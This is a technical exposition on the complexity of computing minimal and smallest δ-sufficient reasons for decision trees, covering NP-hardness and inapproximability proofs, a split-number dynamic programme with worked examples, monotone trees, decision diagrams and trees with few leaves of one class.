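Arenas and colleagues stop explanations from using the auxiliary features by choosing values for them that do not help. Here the instance has b1 = 0, b2 = 1 and b3 = 0. Fixing b1 lowers the chance of reaching a copy of T to 1/4, while fixing b2 or b3 lowers it to 1/2.

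These values give the instance class 0, and for most thresholds a chain of this kind can only come close to δ. Arenas and colleagues solve both problems by putting another chain of auxiliary features on top. A completion gets class 1 if all of these features are 0, as they are in the instance, and otherwise enters the core. With ℓ features, the new chain adds roughly 1/2^ℓ to the score, which makes up for the rounding.

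Fixing k of the new features at 0 could raise the bonus, but only to at most 1/2^(ℓ−k). A set that is not sufficient for T has at least one completion in T with the wrong class, so it loses at least about δ/2^n, where n is the number of features in T. If the chain is somewhat longer than n + k, the bonus is too small to offset this loss.

### The minimal δ-sufficient reason

Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient reason for a decision tree when δ is part of the input. This confirms a conjecture by Izza and co-authors. The proof reduces from Clique, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices with an edge between every two of them. It cannot reduce from the exact problem, because a minimal exact reason is easy to find in a tree.

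The first step turns Clique into a question about a CNF formula. The formula has one variable per vertex, all initially true. Opening a variable means letting a coin flip decide its value. The question is whether we can open at least one variable without lowering the expected number of true clauses.

Let e be the number of edges, and let deg(x) be the number of neighbours of vertex x. It is enough to consider odd k of at least 3 and graphs in which every vertex has at least k−1 neighbours. The formula contains:

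- the clause NOT x for each vertex x, repeated deg(x) − (k−1)/2 times;
- the clause x OR NOT y for each vertex x and each of its neighbours y;
- the clause x OR y for each pair of vertices without an edge, repeated 4e times.

At first, the clauses of the form NOT x are false and all the others are true. Opening x adds 1/2 for each copy of NOT x. It subtracts 1/2 for each clause x OR NOT y in which y is still true, and 1/4 for each one in which y is also open. If r of the neighbours of x are open, the net change at x is (r − (k−1))/4. Each pair of open vertices not joined by an edge subtracts a further e in total.

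For the overall change to be zero or more, some open vertex must have at least k−1 open neighbours, so at least k vertices must be open. The open vertices must also all be neighbours of each other, because a single missing edge subtracts e, while the other terms add up to at most e/2. The answer is therefore yes exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

A triangle with k = 3 shows how deletion can fail here. The formula has nine clauses, six of which are true at first. The expected number of true clauses is 5.5 with one or two variables open, and 6 with all three open. As in the example with 5/8, opening the variables one by one appears to make things worse until the last one is opened.

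The second step turns the formula into a tree. Auxiliary features at the top form a balanced tree that selects one clause, and a subtree below tests that clause's variables. If the auxiliary features are left open, the probability of class 1 is the expected number of true clauses divided by the total number of clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a partial instance has a proper subset that scores at least as well.

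The last step reduces this decision problem to computing a minimal reason for a full instance. The instance must give values to the auxiliary features, but a minimal reason must not use them. Arenas and colleagues therefore give each auxiliary feature a twin. If the two have the same value, the tree continues as before. Otherwise, the class is the value of the auxiliary feature. The instance sets each auxiliary feature to 0 and its twin to 1, so fixing either of them never improves the score, and a minimal reason leaves both open. A few more features give the instance class 1, as in the previous proof.

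Finally, the reduction sets δ to the score of the partial instance in question. An algorithm for minimal reasons then returns this partial instance if no proper subset scores at least δ, and a different one otherwise. The output therefore determines the answer to the original question about the clique.

The value of δ depends on the graph used in the construction, so the theorem doesn't cover a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.95, which is what most users would want. Arenas and colleagues listed this case as open in 2022. The abstract of their 2025 journal version, which adds Kozachinskiy as a coauthor, repeats the general hardness result but includes no answer for fixed δ, so it is safest to treat the question as unsettled.

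### How close an approximation can come

A simple greedy method can approximate the smallest exact reason. It repeatedly chooses the feature that occurs in the most difference sets and discards those sets, until none are left. By a standard result on hitting sets, the result has at most 1 + ln m times as many features as the smallest reason, where m is the number of opposite leaves. For 1,000 opposite leaves, the factor is about 8. In the previous section's example, x1 OR (x2 AND ... AND xn), the greedy method chooses x1 and stops, whereas deleting features in numerical order returns n−1 features.

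Under a standard assumption, no comparable guarantee is possible for δ below 1. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) considers two kinds of tree with n features, each paired with an instance, and an arbitrary ε > 0.

- In the first case, there is a (1−ε)-sufficient reason with at most n^ε features.
- In the second case, there is no ε-sufficient reason with fewer than n − n^ε features.

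He proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two cases apart for all trees unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. A quasi-polynomial running time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The assumption that SAT has no such algorithm is stronger than P ≠ NP, but researchers widely believe it.

With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, the first case means that ten features or fewer guarantee the class with probability 75 per cent. The second means that even a probability of 25 per cent requires at least 9,990 features. An algorithm that always came reasonably close to the smallest size would distinguish the two. In the worst case, then, a polynomial-time algorithm can do little better than return almost all the features, even if it is allowed to return a much less reliable reason than the user asked for.

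Much of this gap comes from padding. Kozachinskiy starts with a tree T for which it is hard to tell whether fixing some features at 1 can bring the probability of class 1 close to 1, or whether it always stays close to 0. He then adds m new features and forms the function

T OR (all the new features are 1),

to be explained at the instance where every feature is 1. If fixing features of T is enough, the explanation is tiny compared with m. If not, the explanation must make it likely that all the new features are 1. Each one left open halves that probability, so the explanation can leave out only a handful.

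The proof that T itself is hard starts from a problem in which each clause must contain exactly one true variable. A tree that picks one clause at random gives only a small difference in probability between solvable and unsolvable cases. To widen this difference, Kozachinskiy runs many independent copies of the tree one after another and takes a vote. The combined tree has quasi-polynomial size, so he needs the stronger assumption about SAT.

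### What the theorems imply about trained trees

As worst-case results, the theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast and correct on every tree, but they do not show that any particular tree is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis and call for parameters that better describe how hard a class of models is in practice.

The trees in the proofs are also unlike trained ones. Kozachinskiy's construction with ε = 1/4 adds 28,561 padding features to a tree with 10 features. The tree for dominating sets has a path that tests every feature. These differences don't prove that reasons are easy to find for trained trees, and only experiments can show how often they are hard to find.

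A smallest exact reason can provably be found quickly when the tree is shallow. If no path tests more than d different features, every difference set has at most d features, and the instance's own path gives a reason with at most d features. A program can pick a difference set it has not yet hit, try each feature in that set, and repeat with the sets that remain. It never needs to choose more than d features, so it explores at most d^d combinations. This bound is 46,656 for d = 6, the depth limit in one of the experiments by Izza and colleagues, but about 10^64 for d = 40, which is too large to be useful.

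Finding probabilistic reasons would still be hard in general under a more realistic model of the data. Arenas and colleagues prove their results for independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and any method that handled all distributions would have to handle this one. They cite 2021 work by Blanc and co-authors as a different approach. Its efficient algorithms may fail with some probability, and they look for reasons that are small compared with the average for the model, instead of the smallest reason for the instance.

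Arenas and colleagues see their results as further evidence that decision trees are not always interpretable. That conclusion depends on measuring interpretability by how hard an explanation is to compute, a measure that Barceló and colleagues propose but do not claim is definitive. By that measure, linear models are more interpretable than trees for finding the smallest reason, but less interpretable for counting the completions in a class. A reader who has a correct four-feature explanation may not care that it is computationally hard to rule out a three-feature one.

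The smallest contrastive explanation, meaning the fewest feature changes that alter the class, is easier to find in a decision tree than the smallest sufficient reason. An algorithm can work up from the leaves, counting the changes needed to reach a different class. At each node, following the instance's branch adds no changes and following the other branch adds one, so the algorithm keeps the branch with the smaller total. Barceló and colleagues show that this takes linear time.

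One can try the same approach for the smallest sufficient reason. At each node, the program either fixes the feature and adds one to the count for the instance's branch, or leaves the feature open and adds together the counts for both branches. In the tree for the four-vertex graph, this gives a total of 4, although {x1, x2} is sufficient. The total is too high because x1 occurs in several subtrees and the program counts it each time. The method would be exact if the two branches below each node had no features in common.

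## Trees whose subtrees share few features

An algorithm can repair the bottom-up count from the previous section by first deciding about the features that occur in both branches below a node, then treating the branches separately. This is fast as long as each node has few such features.

Arenas and colleagues used this idea to prove a theorem about trees with a bounded split number, which measures how many features any subtree shares with the rest of the tree. For every constant c, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient reason in any decision tree whose split number is at most c. The theorem covers exact reasons, where δ = 1. It also covers minimal δ-sufficient reasons, because every smallest reason is minimal.

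### The split number

For a node u, let In(u) be the set of features that the tree tests at u or below it, and let Out(u) be the set of features that it tests at any other node. The features in both sets are the shared features of u. The split number of the tree is

max over all nodes u of |In(u) ∩ Out(u)|.

The tree for f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) has one node for each feature, so no subtree shares a feature with the rest of the tree and the split number is 0. The following tree computes g = x2 AND (x1 OR x3).

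```
x1 = 0: x2 = 0: class 0
        x2 = 1: x3 = 0: class 0
                x3 = 1: class 1
x1 = 1: x2 = 0: class 0
        x2 = 1: class 1
```

Both branches below the root test x2, and no other feature occurs twice, so the split number is 1. The third example is the function from the previous section that is 0 exactly when two of its three features are 1.

```
x1 = 0: x2 = 0: class 1
        x2 = 1: x3 = 0: class 1
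                x3 = 1: class 0
x1 = 1: x2 = 0: x3 = 0: class 1
                x3 = 1: class 0
        x2 = 1: x3 = 0: class 0
                x3 = 1: class 1
```

Here both branches test x2 and x3, so the split number is 2.

Different trees for the same function can have different split numbers. A tree for g that tests x2 first, then x1, then x3 has split number 0 but the same sufficient reasons. No tree for the third function has a lower split number, because whichever feature is at the root, in either branch the value depends on both remaining features.

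A tree has split number 0 exactly when each feature occurs at a single node. Such a tree cannot have more internal nodes than features, which excludes most large trees. The split number is always less than the number of features, because the feature at the root occurs nowhere else.

For a tree that encodes dominating sets, the split number is found by cutting the graph's numbered list of vertices at each point and counting the vertices before the cut that have an arrow to a vertex after it. The largest count is the split number, which is 2 for the four-vertex graph. Unless P = NP, the hardness proof must include graphs in which arrows from many vertices cross the same cut.

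### The table

The algorithm is a dynamic programme that works up from the leaves. At each node u, the answer depends on which of the shared features the explanation fixes. That choice also affects other parts of the tree and isn't yet known, so the algorithm computes an answer for every possible choice and stores the answers in a table.

Let J be a set of shared features of u, and let b be a budget. The table entry P(u, b, J) is the highest probability of reaching a leaf with the instance's class, starting from u, under two conditions:

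- among the shared features of u, the explanation fixes exactly those in J;
- among the features that occur only at or below u, it fixes at most b.

At a leaf, the entry is 1 if the leaf has the instance's class and 0 otherwise. For an internal node u, let i be the feature that u tests, v the child on the instance's branch, and w the other child. A feature is a joint feature of u if it occurs in both the subtrees rooted at v and w but nowhere outside the subtree rooted at u. In the tree for g, x2 is a joint feature of the root.

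The program tries every set R of at most b joint features to fix, and pays |R| from the budget. There are three cases.

1. If i is in J, the explanation fixes it, and every completion that reaches u goes on to v. The entry is the maximum over R of P(v, b − |R|, J ∪ R).
2. If i is a shared feature outside J, it is open, and half of the completions go each way. The entry is the maximum of ½ P(v, b1, J ∪ R) + ½ P(w, b2, J ∪ R) over all R and all ways to divide the remaining budget, b1 + b2 = b − |R|.
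3. If i is not a shared feature, the program may choose. It takes the larger of the value for an open feature, as in case 2, and the value for a fixed feature, as in case 1 but with a budget of b − 1.

When the program looks up the entry for a child, it ignores any features in J ∪ R that do not occur in that child's subtree.

At the root, J is empty because nothing lies outside the tree. The size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason is the smallest k for which P(root, k, ∅) is at least δ. The program recovers the reason itself by recording which choice gave each maximum.

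The recurrence counts each feature once. A feature that occurs at several nodes is a joint feature of exactly one node, the lowest one whose subtree contains all its occurrences, and the program counts it there. Below that node, the feature belongs to J and adds nothing. A feature that occurs once adds 1 in case 3. In the table that Arenas and colleagues define, the feature limit for a subtree includes the fixed shared features. A program that uses their convention must subtract the overlap when it adds the limits for two branches, or it will count the same feature two or three times.

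Once J and R are settled, no undecided feature occurs in both branches, so the branches can be optimized separately except that they share the budget. The factor of one half is correct because no feature occurs twice on a path, so reaching u gives no information about the open features below it.

In the four-vertex tree, the joint features of the root are x2 and x3. Suppose the program fixes x2 there and leaves x3 and x4 open. Fixing x2 is enough for the branch with x4 = 0. In the other branch, x1 is a joint feature of the node that tests x3, and fixing it once settles all three places where it occurs. This gives the correct total of 2, while the simpler count gave 4.

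### A worked example

For g, the instance is (1,1,1), which has class 1. The program fills in the lower nodes first.

| Node | x2 | Budget 0 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | not shared here | 1/2 | 1 |
| x2, below x1 = 0 | open | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x2, below x1 = 0 | fixed | 1/2 | 1 |
| x2, below x1 = 1 | open | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2, below x1 = 1 | fixed | 1 | 1 |

For example, the second row comes from case 2. When x2 is open, half the completions reach class 0 directly and the other half reach x3, so the entry is half the value for x3.

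The root tests x1, which occurs nowhere else in the tree, so the program can either fix x1 or leave it open. At the root, it also makes this choice for x2, the feature that the subtrees share.

| Budget | Fixed features | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | x1 | value for x1 = 1, x2 open | 1/2 |
| 1 | x3 | 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | x2 | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 | 3/4 |
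| 2 | x1, x2 | value for x1 = 1, x2 fixed | 1 |
| 2 | x2, x3 | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 | 1 |

The best probabilities are 3/8, 3/4 and 1 for budgets of 0, 1 and 2 features. The smallest 3/4-sufficient reason therefore contains only x2, and the smallest exact reasons contain two features.

The user does not have to choose δ in advance, because one run gives the best probability for every length up to the maximum allowed. The user can then see how much an extra feature raises the probability before deciding. In this example, the second feature raises it from 75 to 100 per cent.

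The table also works for functions on which deletion fails. For the third tree at (1,1,1), the best probabilities with budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 features are 5/8, 5/8, 5/8 and 1. The budget is only an upper limit, so the program keeps the empty set until the budget reaches 3, when it fixes all three features.

### Running time

Suppose the tree has N internal nodes and split number c, and the program considers budgets from 0 to k. A node has at most c shared features and hence at most 2^c possible sets J, so the table has at most N(k+1)2^c entries. For each entry, the program tries at most 2^c sets R and at most k+1 ways to divide the budget. The total number of steps is at most proportional to

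N · (k+1)² · 4^c.

The probabilities are fractions whose denominators can be as large as 2^n for n features, so exact arithmetic needs long integers, which add only a polynomial factor. Arenas and colleagues state the theorem for constant c, but the bound also implies that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the split number, because c never appears in the exponent of N or k.

A split number of 10 gives up to 1,024 sets J for each node and budget. With 1,000 internal nodes and budgets from 0 to 10, the table has about 11 million entries, which fit easily in a laptop's memory. The bound on the number of steps is about 130 billion.

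That bound is loose, because a joint feature of u is a shared feature of both children. Each child has at most c shared features, so a node with many joint features can have few others. The shared and joint features of a node therefore number at most (3c+1)/2 together. For c = 10 this rounds down to 15, so a node has at most 2^15 combinations of J and R instead of 2^20, and the bound falls to about 4 billion steps.

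With a split number of 20, the same tree could need a table of more than 11 billion entries and about 130 trillion steps. The method probably becomes impractical at a split number between 10 and 20, depending on how many nodes come close to the maximum.

Computing exact reasons takes less work because the program can drop the budget and store, for each node and each J, the fewest further features that guarantee the class. The table then has at most N · 2^c entries, which is about a million for 1,000 nodes and c = 10.

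### Split numbers of trained trees

Most programs that learn decision trees work greedily. At each node they choose the test that best separates the training examples that reach it, without regard to the tests in other branches. If income helps to predict default among both homeowners and tenants, the program will probably test income in both branches. Each repetition can raise the split number.

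Large trees over few features are the worst case. A tree with 200 leaves has 199 internal nodes, so with 15 features it tests each feature about 13 times on average. Its split number may well be close to the maximum of 14. The table then helps little, but a program can score all 32,768 subsets of the 15 features.

The algorithm is most useful for trees that test many features, each in only a few places. A hundred features have too many subsets to try them all, but if the split number is 8, the table needs at most 256 sets J per node and budget. Trees over pixels or words might have this form, since different branches can pick different features that carry similar information. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have published split numbers for trees trained on real data. The experiments by Arenas and colleagues test their SAT encodings, not this algorithm.

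Anyone with a trained tree can measure its split number in three steps:

1. Count how often each feature occurs in the whole tree.
2. Work up from the leaves, adding the counts of the two children and the node's own test, to find how often each feature occurs in each subtree.
3. At each node, count the features that occur in its subtree at least once but less often than in the whole tree. The largest result is the split number.

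Computing a tree's split number takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, or about 100,000 steps for 1,000 nodes and 100 features. This has to be done only once per tree, because the split number doesn't depend on the instance.

The maximum alone can be misleading, because a tree may have one node with many shared and joint features and a thousand nodes with few. A better estimate of the work is the sum of 2^(shared + joint features) over all nodes, multiplied by (k+1)². If the result is in the billions or less, the table is a reasonable choice. Otherwise, a solver is better.

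Shallow trees always have a moderate split number. If no path has more than d tests, each subtree of the root has at most 2^(d−1) − 1 internal nodes, and the split number cannot exceed this. The limit is 7 for d = 4 and 15 for d = 5, but 31 for d = 6, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

The user can also reduce the work by excluding features from the explanation. Arenas and colleagues allow the program to start from a partial instance, in which some features are already open. These features don't need to be in J or R, however often the tree tests them. For example, a bank could leave out a technical risk score that it doesn't want explanations to mention, which could also make the computation faster. However, fixing all the remaining features may not be enough to reach the desired probability.

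Numeric features make the split number harder to interpret. If each threshold becomes its own Boolean feature, tests for "aged at least 40" in one branch and "aged at least 41" in another count as different features. This makes the split number lower than if age counted as one feature, but the table then also gives weight to impossible combinations of these features.

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is like a decision tree except that several nodes can share a child. It is free if no path tests a feature twice, and ordered if all paths test the features in the same order. Sharing children can save a great deal of space. For example, the parity function is 1 when an odd number of its n features are 1. Every tree for it has 2^n leaves and split number n−1, but an ordered BDD needs at most two nodes per feature, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

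Arenas and colleagues ask whether their result extends to free diagrams and leave the question open. The definition of the split number cannot carry over unchanged. In the parity diagram, the part below any node shares only one feature with the rest, the one that the node tests, so the split number would be 1 under the original definition. But the two children of a node lead to the same nodes further down, so their features overlap almost completely, and a program that treated the children separately would count the same features repeatedly. A useful measure for diagrams would have to account for this overlap.

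More is known about exact reasons. The walk that checks a sufficient reason in a tree also works in a free diagram if the program records which nodes it has visited. Finding a smallest reason is therefore still in NP, and Barceló and colleagues show that it is NP-complete.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give a formula that represents all the sufficient reasons of a decision, and it applies directly to free and ordered diagrams. The idea is easy to see on the tree for g. Let k1, k2 and k3 be true if the explanation fixes x1, x2 and x3. An explanation is sufficient at a node if it is sufficient on the instance's branch and either fixes the node's feature or is also sufficient on the other branch. For g this gives

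k2 AND (k1 OR (k3 AND k2)),

whose prime implicants are (k1 AND k2) and (k2 AND k3), the two minimal reasons. In a diagram, a program builds the formula for each node once and reuses it wherever branches merge, so the result stays small. However, finding the shortest prime implicant of such a formula is still hard.

For ordered diagrams, Ordyniak and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding a smallest exact reason is fixed-parameter tractable in a different parameter, the diagram's width. The width is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature after the diagram is expanded so that every path tests every feature. The parity diagram has width 2, so it is easy by this measure.

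Their proof uses a more general theorem about Boolean circuits of small rankwidth. Roughly, a circuit has small rankwidth if one can repeatedly cut it into smaller parts so that the connections across each cut follow only a few patterns. They express "this set of inputs is a sufficient reason" as a logical formula of fixed length that quantifies over all consistent ways to assign values to the circuit's gates. A known algorithm then finds the smallest set that satisfies the formula. The circuit may also contain a few gates that take a majority vote.

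The same theorem explains why the split number works for exact reasons. In a circuit built from a decision tree, the part for a subtree connects to the rest of the circuit only through its output and its shared features, so a small split number gives a circuit of small rankwidth.

This approach does not cover δ below 1, because the logical formula can express that all completions have the right class but not that 90 per cent of them do. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) replaces the formula with an algorithm that counts completions. The algorithm works for trees with few leaves of one class and for two kinds of rule-based classifier. The paper lists ordered diagrams among the open cases.

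### Other distributions of the features

Arenas and colleagues prove the theorem only for independent, uniformly distributed features, and leave more general distributions, including correlated ones, for future work.

If the features are independent but not uniform, let q be the probability that feature i has the instance's value. In cases 2 and 3, the program replaces the two factors of ½ with q for the instance's branch and 1 − q for the other. The rest of the argument still holds, because reaching a node does not change the probabilities of the open features below it.

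The change can alter the explanation. Suppose that x2 is 1 in 90 per cent of cases, while x1 and x3 are still 1 half of the time. For g at (1,1,1), fixing x2 still gives a probability of 3/4, but fixing x1 or x3 now gives 9/10. At δ = 0.8, one feature is enough, whereas the uniform distribution requires two. Although x2 matters most to the function, fixing it now raises the probability less than fixing x1 or x3, because x2 is probably 1 anyway.

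Correlated features are a more serious problem. Suppose x1 and x3 always have the same value, and x2 is independent of them. With x2 fixed, g is 1 only when x1 and x3 are both 1, which has probability 1/2. The table would give 3/4 because it counts completions in which x1 and x3 differ. At δ = 3/4, it would return {x2}, although the true smallest reason has two features.

The algorithm cannot correct this by changing a factor at each node. When features are correlated, fixing one in the left branch can change the probabilities in the right branch, even if the right branch never tests it. The table entry for a subtree would then depend on choices about features outside it, and the split number does not limit the number of such features. If the features fall into small groups that are independent of each other, the algorithm could probably treat a feature as shared whenever its group occurs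 both inside and outside the subtree. The table would stay small only if few groups occurred in both places.

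## Monotone trees, and trees with few leaves of one class

The split number is large when a tree tests the same features in many branches, but two other restrictions allow such repetition. In a monotone tree, the deletion algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient reason for every δ. In a tree with few leaves of one class, a program can find a smallest reason by working mainly with those leaves.

### Why deletion works on monotone trees

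A classifier is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. For example, f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) is monotone. A function of three features that is 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise, is not monotone, because changing (1,0,0) to (1,1,0) changes the class from 1 to 0. A feature that counts against class 1, such as "past default" in a loan application, can be made to fit the definition by replacing it with its negation, "no past default".

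Let the score of a set of features be the fraction of its completions that have the instance's class. Suppose the instance has class 1 and some feature is open. The completions form pairs that differ only in that feature. In each pair, if the completion with value 0 has class 1, so does the one with value 1. Fixing the feature at 1 therefore never lowers the score, and fixing it at 0 never raises it.

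Arenas and colleagues proved that if a δ-sufficient reason in a monotone model is not minimal, one can drop a single feature from it and the remaining features are still a δ-sufficient reason.

- If the reason contains a feature with the value 0, dropping that feature never lowers the score.
- If all its features have the value 1, some proper subset still scores at least δ, because the reason is not minimal. Add the missing features back one at a time until only one is missing. Each addition fixes a feature at 1, so the score stays at or above δ.

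For an instance of class 0, the values 0 and 1 swap roles. The lemma rules out the problem in the earlier examples, where removing any one feature lowers the score too far but removing several restores it.

The algorithm is the same as for exact reasons, except that it computes a score at each step. Here is the run for f, the instance (1,1,1) and δ = 3/4.

| Feature | Set without it | Score | Action |
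|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3 | 1 | remove x1 |
| x2 | x3 | 3/4 | remove x2 |
| x3 | none | 5/8 | keep x3 |

The result is {x3}. The run takes polynomial time, because scores are easy to compute in any tree.

A single pass over the features is enough only if the algorithm first removes those whose values count against the class. For the instance (1,0,1) and δ = 5/8, a pass in numerical order keeps x1, because the score without it is 1/2, and then removes x2 and x3. It returns {x1}, although the empty set scores 5/8. Removing x2 = 0 raised the scores of the remaining sets, which made x1 unnecessary. The version by Arenas and colleagues avoids this error by starting again from the first feature after every removal.

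In a monotone tree, a minimal reason therefore never includes a feature whose value counts against the decision, and the algorithm that removes such features first never returns a reason containing one. For example, the explanation for an approval contains only facts in the applicant's favour.

It is less clear how much the guarantee adds in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) cites experiments by Izza and co-authors on ordinary decision trees, in which 99.8 per cent of the computed reasons were provably minimal. Even without monotonicity, deletion seems to fail rarely on trained trees, though it can fail on constructed ones.

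The failure also occurs only when explaining one decision at a time. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, average the score of a set of features over all instances and prove that, for any classifier, this average never falls when the set grows. For the non-monotone function above, the averages for zero, one, two and three features are 17/32, 9/16, 5/8 and 1, but the score for the single instance (1,1,1) falls when the first feature is added. Deletion therefore finds a minimal set for the averaged score in any tree, but that set describes the model as a whole and may explain a particular decision badly.

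### Other monotone models

The proof of the lemma uses only monotonicity, and the algorithm uses the tree only to count completions. Arenas and colleagues therefore state their theorem for every class of monotone models for which counting the class-1 completions takes polynomial time. Free decision diagrams qualify, because a program can compute the fraction of class-1 completions at each node once and reuse it wherever branches merge.

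Linear models with non-negative weights are monotone too, but counting their completions exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula. Sampling can replace exact counting if a small error is acceptable. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a standard bound under which, for any classifier, about 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate a score to within 0.01 with probability 99 per cent. A deletion algorithm that uses these estimates may misjudge sets whose score is very close to δ.

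The lemma also holds for independent, non-uniform features, because the ratio between the probabilities of the two completions is then the same in every pair. It can fail when features are correlated. If x1 = 1 makes x2 = 1 less likely and the class depends mostly on x2, fixing x1 at 1 can lower the score even though the classifier is monotone.

### The smallest reason in a monotone tree

A simple algorithm finds a smallest exact reason in any monotone tree in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues mistakenly remark that the problem stays hard on monotone trees, reasoning that the hardness proof by Barceló and colleagues uses only such trees. The proof also uses trees that are not monotone, such as the one for the four-vertex graph. In that tree, the input in which only x2 is 1 has class 1, but changing x4 to 1 as well gives class 0.

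Suppose again that the instance has class 1. If any completion of a set has class 0, the one with every open feature at 0 does, so it is enough to check that completion. If it has class 1, it ends at a leaf of class 1, and every feature that must be 1 on the path to that leaf belongs to the set. Those features are sufficient by themselves, because an input with the value 1 for them and 0 for everything else follows the same path. This gives the following algorithm:

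1. For each leaf of class 1, list the features that must be 1 on its path.
2. Discard every list that contains a feature with the value 0 in the instance.
3. Return the shortest remaining list.

For f and (1,1,1), the lists are {x1} and {x2, x3}, and the algorithm returns {x1}. Every minimal exact reason is one of the lists, so a decision in a monotone tree has no more minimal reasons than the tree has leaves of the same class, and the exponential numbers described earlier cannot occur.

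Finding a smallest reason is harder for monotone models in general. An AND of ORs is monotone, and its smallest reason for the instance where every feature is 1 is a smallest hitting set of the ORs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites a proof that finding a smallest reason for monotone neural networks is W[2]-hard in the size of the reason.

The algorithm above does not work for δ below 1, because the score then depends on all the completions and not just the worst one. In 2022 Arenas and colleagues asked whether finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason in a monotone tree is hard for every fixed δ. The algorithm shows that it is not hard for δ = 1, unless P = NP, but the question appears to be open for smaller δ. The hardness proofs by Arenas and colleagues and by Kozachinskiy use trees that are not monotone, and Koriche and Bounia's November 2026 survey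 of hardness results lists no such results for monotone trees.

A practical compromise is to compute a smallest exact reason and then run the deletion algorithm on it. This gives a minimal δ-sufficient reason no longer than the smallest exact one. For f with δ = 3/4, the result is {x1} instead of {x3}, and only {x1} guarantees the class.

### Testing for monotonicity and imposing it

A tree is monotone exactly when every pair of a class-1 leaf and a class-0 leaf has a feature that is 1 on the path to the class-1 leaf and 0 on the path to the class-0 leaf. If some pair has no such feature, monotonicity is violated by two inputs, one with the values on the path to the class-1 leaf and 0 elsewhere, and the other with the values on the path to the class-0 leaf and 1 elsewhere. The second input has a 1 wherever the first does, but the first has class 1 and the second has class 0. If every pair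 has such a feature, no violation is possible.

For the non-monotone function, one class-1 leaf requires x1 = x2 = 0, and one class-0 leaf requires x1 = 0 and x2 = x3 = 1. The path to the class-1 leaf doesn't require any variable to be 1, so the test fails, and the inputs (0,0,0) and (0,1,1) violate monotonicity. The test takes time proportional to the number of leaf pairs times the length of a path. A tree with 500 leaves of each class has 250,000 pairs.

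Ordinary training can't be expected to produce a monotone tree, since one split on noisy data is enough to break monotonicity. Some learning programs can enforce it. Since version 1.4, the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn has let users set a direction for each feature of a two-class tree, and it rejects splits that would violate the setting. The constraint reduces accuracy where the true relation isn't monotone, as with blood pressure, which can be dangerously high or low.

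### Exact reasons with few leaves of one class

Let m be the number of class-0 leaves or the number of class-1 leaves, whichever is smaller. A fraud detector with 300 leaves, six of them labelled fraud, has m = 6. Either m or the split number can be small when the other is large. A tree whose root leads to two long chains over the same 100 features can have m = 2 and a split number of 100. A large tree that never repeats a feature has split number 0 but can have many leaves of both classes, and therefore a large m.

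If the decision to explain is "no fraud", the detector has six opposite leaves and hence six difference sets, and a smallest reason is a smallest hitting set of these. A program can find one by dynamic programming over sets of leaves. For each set L of opposite leaves, let best(L) be the fewest features that hit the difference sets of all the leaves in L. Let H(i) be the leaves whose difference sets contain feature i. Then best(∅) = 0, and for any other L

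best(L) = 1 + the minimum of best(L without H(i)) over all features i that hit a leaf in L.

In the tree for the four-vertex graph, x1 hits every opposite leaf except the one for vertex 4. One more feature hits that leaf, so the total is 2, which matches the known answer.

With n features, this takes about 2^m × n steps. For n = 100, that is about 100,000 steps when m = 10 and 100 million when m = 20, but about 10^14 when m = 40.

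If the decision is "fraud", the detector has 294 opposite leaves, so this method is impractical. The program can instead check, for each subset of the six fraud leaves, whether some reason keeps exactly those leaves reachable. If the paths to the chosen leaves use both branches below a node, that node's feature must be open, and if they use only the instance's branch, it must be fixed. No reason matches the subset if the paths use only the other branch at some node, or if a feature must be both open and fixed.

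For f and (1,1,1), the leaves of class 1 are A, which requires x1 = 1, and B, which requires x1 = 0 and x2 = x3 = 1. The subset {A} gives the reason {x1}, and the subset {A, B} gives the reason {x2, x3}. The subset {B} fails because B requires x1 = 0, but the instance has x1 = 1. The method's running time is about 2^m times the size of the tree, and for the fraud detector it checks at most 64 subsets.

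Ordyniak and colleagues used a more general method in 2024 to prove that finding a smallest exact reason is fixed-parameter tractable in m. They convert the tree into a Boolean circuit with one AND gate for each leaf of the rarer class. Removing those m gates leaves no cycles, so the whole circuit has rankwidth at most 3 × 2^m, and their theorem about circuits of small rankwidth applies. The theorem also covers contrastive explanations and some ensembles, but it gives no explicit running time that would help a programmer.

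### Probabilistic reasons with few leaves of one class

For δ below 1, Ordyniak and colleagues instead use the counting algorithm from their 2026 paper. It treats the path to each leaf of the rarer class as a term, which is a list of required feature values. Each input reaches only one leaf, so the algorithm counts the completions that satisfy each term and adds these counts to get the number in the rarer class. Subtracting this sum from the total gives the number in the other class. For f with x2 fixed at 1, two completions satisfy the term for A and one satisfies the term for B, so three of the four completions have class 1.

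The algorithm then groups features that appear the same way in every term. A term can require a feature to be 1, require it to be 0, or omit it, so there are at most 3^m groups. Swapping two features in the same group does not change the count if they have the same value in the instance, so a reason is fully described by how many features it fixes for each combination of group and value.

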